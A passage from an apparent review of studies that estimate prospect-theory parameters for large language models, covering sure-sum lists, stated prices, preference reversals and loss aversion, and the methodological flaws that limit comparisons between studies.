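### Seven sure sums per gamble

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) applied the method to nine models, including GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used 56 gambles and sampled each one 100 times. Each prompt described a gamble, stated its expected value and listed seven sure sums. The model had to accept or reject each sum.

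Before fitting any parameters, the researchers checked whether each model had a single switching point in more than 80% of its replies. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, so the study has no risk estimates for Claude or Gemini. The check keeps meaningless answers out of the results, but it can also exclude a respondent with a clear preference. If she made errors in 5% of rows, she would contradict herself on about 22% of seven-row lists, which is enough to fail.

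Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of gains, and both were less risk averse for gains than the students Tversky and Kahneman tested. With losses, GPT-4 avoided risk, whereas GPT-4 Turbo sought it and distorted probabilities more than people do. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable on losses, sometimes making riskier choices than its stated strategy called for.

The study also reports weaker loss aversion than in people, but this result is doubtful. Ross and colleagues write that they used mixed gambles. Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, suspect that they did not, because the estimates of λ were much less precise than the others. Tversky and Kahneman's published data also contain 56 gambles, none of which mix gains and losses. If the suspicion is right, the good fit (an R² of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo)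 does not support the estimates of λ, since every value of λ would fit equally well.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, adapted the same prompt to test whether models adjust their choices to a description of a person. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and 400 invented people aged 20 to 60, half of them women. The prompt again stated the expected value and told the model to start with "accept", switch once to "reject" and stay there, so the study could not record a model switching more than once.

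In simpler tasks, the descriptions had a large effect. Llama classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When it had $10 to divide between a stock fund and government bonds, it put $6.33 into stocks for the men and $5.11 for the women. On the lists of sure sums, the difference vanished:

| | σ for gains | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, men | −0.218 | 0.52 |
| Llama, women | −0.219 | 0.49 |
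| OLMo, men | −0.005 | 1.03 |
| OLMo, women | −0.005 | 1.04 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot carry a persona over into a complex economic task, but the lists may also have been too coarse to detect a persona's effect. The example in their prompt is a gamble with a 30% chance of $200 and otherwise $100, with sure sums of $200, $178.18, $158.74, $141.42, $125.99, $112.25 and $100. Someone who goes by the expected value of $130 accepts $141.42 and rejects $125.99, as does anyone who doesn't distort probabilities and has a σ between −1.44 and 0.56. A persona could therefore change σ by 0.5 without changing any answers to this gamble, although other gambles may have been more sensitive.

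Ross and colleagues' sure amounts had the same uneven spacing. For a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50, the first step between sure losses was from $50 to $52.60, and the last was from $82.29 to $100. The gamble's expected loss of $95 fell within that last step, which was the widest. Hartley and colleagues describe a second round in this method, with evenly spaced amounts between the last accepted and the first rejected amount, while Liu and colleagues describe only one round.

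The formula that Liu and colleagues print also leaves out a step. It sets the observed certainty equivalent, in dollars, equal to the gamble's value without converting that value back into dollars. This makes a large difference when σ is not close to zero. For example, a respondent with σ = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities finds an even chance of $100 exactly as good as a sure $25, but the shortened formula would give her a σ of 0.15. On gambles with only losses, where λ should have no effect, the formula would also let λ make up for part of any mismatch. Llama's λ of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model cares less about losses than about gains. OLMo's figures are more informative, because the shortened formula is correct for someone who follows expected value, and OLMo's σ and λ are close to that person's values of 0 and 1.

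### GPT-4o and expected value

Hartley and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, without a list, for the smallest sum it would accept instead of the gamble or, for losses, the most negative one. The prompt asked for a reason and ended with "Lets think about this step by step". They ran each of Tversky and Kahneman's 56 gambles 15 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the medians with those of the students.

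| Gamble | Expected value | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $200 | $2 | $10 | $2 |
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $14 | $5 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $36 | $50 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $95 | $78 | $95 |
| 5% chance of $150, otherwise $50 | $55 | $64 | $54 |
| 75% chance of losing $150, otherwise losing $50 | −$125 | −$113 | −$112 |

The students pay too much for small chances of a gain and too little for large ones, as people usually do. GPT-4o's median equals the expected value in 54 of the 56 gambles, and the exceptions are in the last two rows of the table. To estimate λ, the researchers added 56 mixed gambles from a public collection of choice problems. They found slight risk aversion for gains, and every other parameter was statistically indistinguishable from the value that expected-value reasoning predicts. They describe GPT-4o as a "risk-neutral rational agent".

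This description assumes that the model's answers reflect an attitude to risk. GPT-4o may instead have treated the question as an exercise with a correct answer. A request to reason step by step about a percentage and two dollar amounts looks much like a textbook problem whose solution is the expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues found that written reasoning moved older OpenAI models' answers closer to the expected value.

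GPT-4o's answers in the other format support this reading. Hartley and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt from Ross and colleagues, and the model's certainty equivalents for losses varied widely, some with the wrong sign. GPT-4o often misread the size of negative amounts in the list. A stable attitude to risk should not depend so heavily on whether the model names one sum or marks seven listed ones, though confusion about negative numbers could have hidden one here.

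Recall of the published answers is a less likely explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's table has been in print since 1992, but a model that had memorised it would have answered $36 for the coin toss, not $50.

However, an answer can reflect both calculation and preference. Someone can work out that a coin toss pays $50 on average and still ask for only $40, so a model that answers $50 in some sense uses the average as its price. GPT-4o's answers also changed when the researchers put a personality description before the question. Adjectives such as "imaginative" and "curious" made it less risk averse for gains, and their opposites made it more risk averse (a correlation of 0.63 between the strength of the description and the exponent). But no description made it prefer a gamble to a sure gain of the same expected value.

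A better test would make the calculation easy but give the model a reason to depart from it. For instance, the prompt could describe a user who owes $40 in rent tomorrow, has no other money and must choose between a sure $45 and a coin toss for $100. A model with a general preference for expected value would recommend the toss. If it recommended the $45, its answers to the abstract gambles would be a poor guide to the advice it gives. The simplest check is to compare the model's prices with its choices, because a model that values gambles at their expected value should also choose the gamble with the higher expected value.

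### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

People's choices between gambles often disagree with the prices they put on them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal in Las Vegas two years later.

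Under prospect theory, such answers contradict each other as directly as multiple switching does. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 both have an expected value of $8. If a respondent does not distort probabilities, choosing the $10 gamble implies a σ above 0, while pricing the $32 gamble higher implies a σ below 0. Allowing for probability weighting does not remove the contradiction, because the theory gives each gamble the same value whether the respondent is choosing or pricing.

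A preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls found the same tendency in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight control pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. For each pair, the model chose between the gambles in one call and named a selling price for each gamble in two others, with no memory of its earlier answers. The experiment asked each question ten times in each of three wordings at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings of each model.

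Because the answers come from separate calls, the inconsistency rate has to combine two shares. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of calls but prices it higher in only 35% of comparisons. A randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices then disagree with probability

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59.

The results for the main wording, averaged over the four models, were:

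| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Safer gamble chosen, riskier one priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Riskier gamble chosen, safer one priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

A model that guessed every answer would reach 50%, so the total of 48.4% is not by itself evidence of a reversal. The evidence is that the human pattern was about four times as common as its opposite at the lowest setting and almost five times as common at the highest, whereas guessing would produce both kinds of disagreement equally often. Disagreement was rare on the control pairs, so the models could evidently compare gambles when probability and prize did not favor different gambles.

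More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5, but did not eliminate it in any. The remaining inconsistency is some evidence against the idea that reasoning models simply calculate expected values. A model that did so in every call would give the gamble with the higher expected value the higher price and also choose it. But some pairs had nearly equal expected values, so a model could have calculated its prices and then chosen the safer gamble because the values were so close.

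One explanation of the human reversal is that people focus on the amounts of money when asked for a price and on the chance of winning when asked to choose. The models may respond to the wording in a similar way, or they may have learned the pattern from the many texts that discuss it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its write-up is still a draft. Even so, it suggests that a model will look more tolerant of long shots in certainty equivalents from stated prices than in its choices, so estimates of σ and α from the two methods may differ.

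### Loss aversion in direct choices

In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg published λ estimates for nine newer models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. Each model chose between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes, with stakes from £0.20 to £12, rather than completing a list or stating a price. Each model did 30 runs of 90 such choices. In a third of the choices, the gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, and the sure amount was £0. The choice rule had a separate parameter for decisiveness, which Wang, Lin and colleagues had left out.

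The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the human estimates of around 2. The highest was for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model whose choices no version of prospect theory fitted well. The highest among the six closed-weight commercial models was 1.19.

Even these numbers are not fully comparable. Marks and Vollberg allowed gains and losses to have different exponents, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. The table converts their estimates from pounds to pence. Its last column gives the gain that would offset an even chance of losing £5 for each model, which is the same in any unit.

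| Model | λ in pounds | λ in pence | Gain that offsets a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.54 | £5.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 1.05 | £5.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 1.21 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 1.17 | £5.33 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 1.07 | £5.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 1.05 | £2.48 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest λ, but Gemini 3 Flash needs a slightly larger possible gain to accept a gamble that could lose £5. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for people imply a gain of about £13.70, so these models are much less loss averse than people by either measure. GPT-4o mini's apparent loss seeking is better described as poor choice, since it took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value.

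The slight loss aversion of the other five models may only reflect how they break ties. All the amounts came from a fixed set of 20, in which any gain larger than a loss is at least 11% larger. A respondent who demanded a gain 1% larger than the loss would therefore make the same choices between mixed gambles and £0 as one who demanded a gain 10% larger. Most models also chose the sure option when the expected values were equal, and in a mixed gamble this alone pushes λ just above 1.

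The study's σ values are harder to use. Every chance was 50%, so the study could not estimate probability weighting, and the fits in the table used only the mixed gambles. In these gambles, curvature mainly affects how much more decisive a model becomes as the stakes rise. Gemini 3 Flash has a σ of 0.66, which would normally mean that it would accept £1.29 in place of a 50% chance of £10. Yet it took gambles at least 94% of the time when they had the higher expected value, so its σ can't be a measure of that kind of caution.

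Context affected λ in one of the two models that Marks and Vollberg examined more closely. In a fit to all three kinds of gamble, Kimi K2.5's λ was 1.07 when each choice was presented separately, 1.18 when its earlier answers were included and 1.28 when all the gambles were in one prompt. GPT-5 nano's estimates stayed between 1.005 and 1.04.

Marks and Vollberg also had the models rate how a gain or loss would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in its own prompt, the asymmetry reversed, with eight of the nine models rating gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains near +50 and large losses only around −25. Inferring loss aversion from these ratings would suggest that the model weights losses less than gains, but its choices give them almost equal weight.

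### Estimates by task

GPT-4 Turbo is the only commercial model with estimates from both lists 1 to 3 and a list of sure sums, although the two studies may have used different versions of it. The averages from lists 1 to 3 imply that it would accept about $20 in place of an even chance of $100. Ross and colleagues found that it did not distort probabilities and showed less curvature than people do, which implies that it would require more than $45. They gave the expected value in their prompt, while Jia and colleagues left it out and prohibited any explanation. The two estimates for this one model differ by more than most models differ from each other in either study.

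The table below puts the commercial estimates into one convention, where σ is 1 minus the exponent for gains. The studies use different weighting formulas, so the table gives the weight of a 10% chance, which would be 0.10 without distortion. A dash means the study has no comparable estimate.

| Task | Model | σ | Weight of a 10% chance | λ | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
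| Lists 1–3, forced single switch (Jia and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.48 | σ and the weight together imply a reply that the prompt ruled out |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.15 | 6.32 | λ depends on the midpoint of a very wide interval |
| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.33 | λ may come from the $10 of starting money |
| Lists 1–3, row by row (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5-Mini | 0.55 | 0.00 | 4.00 | λ is at the limit of the search, and σ also reflects decisiveness |
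| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1.50 | σ also reflects decisiveness |
| Seven sure sums (Ross and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | below 0.12 | about 0.10 | – | The prompt stated the expected value, and the gambles may not have revealed λ |
| Stated price (Hartley and colleagues) | GPT-4o | just above 0 | about 0.10 | about 1 | The prompt invited calculation |
| Even-chance gamble or sure amount (Marks and Vollberg) | Six closed commercial models | – | – | 0.88 to 1.19 | λ depends on the unit of money |
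| Lists of sure sums, people (Tversky and Kahneman) | 25 students | 0.12 | 0.19 | 2.25 | Human benchmark from 1992 |
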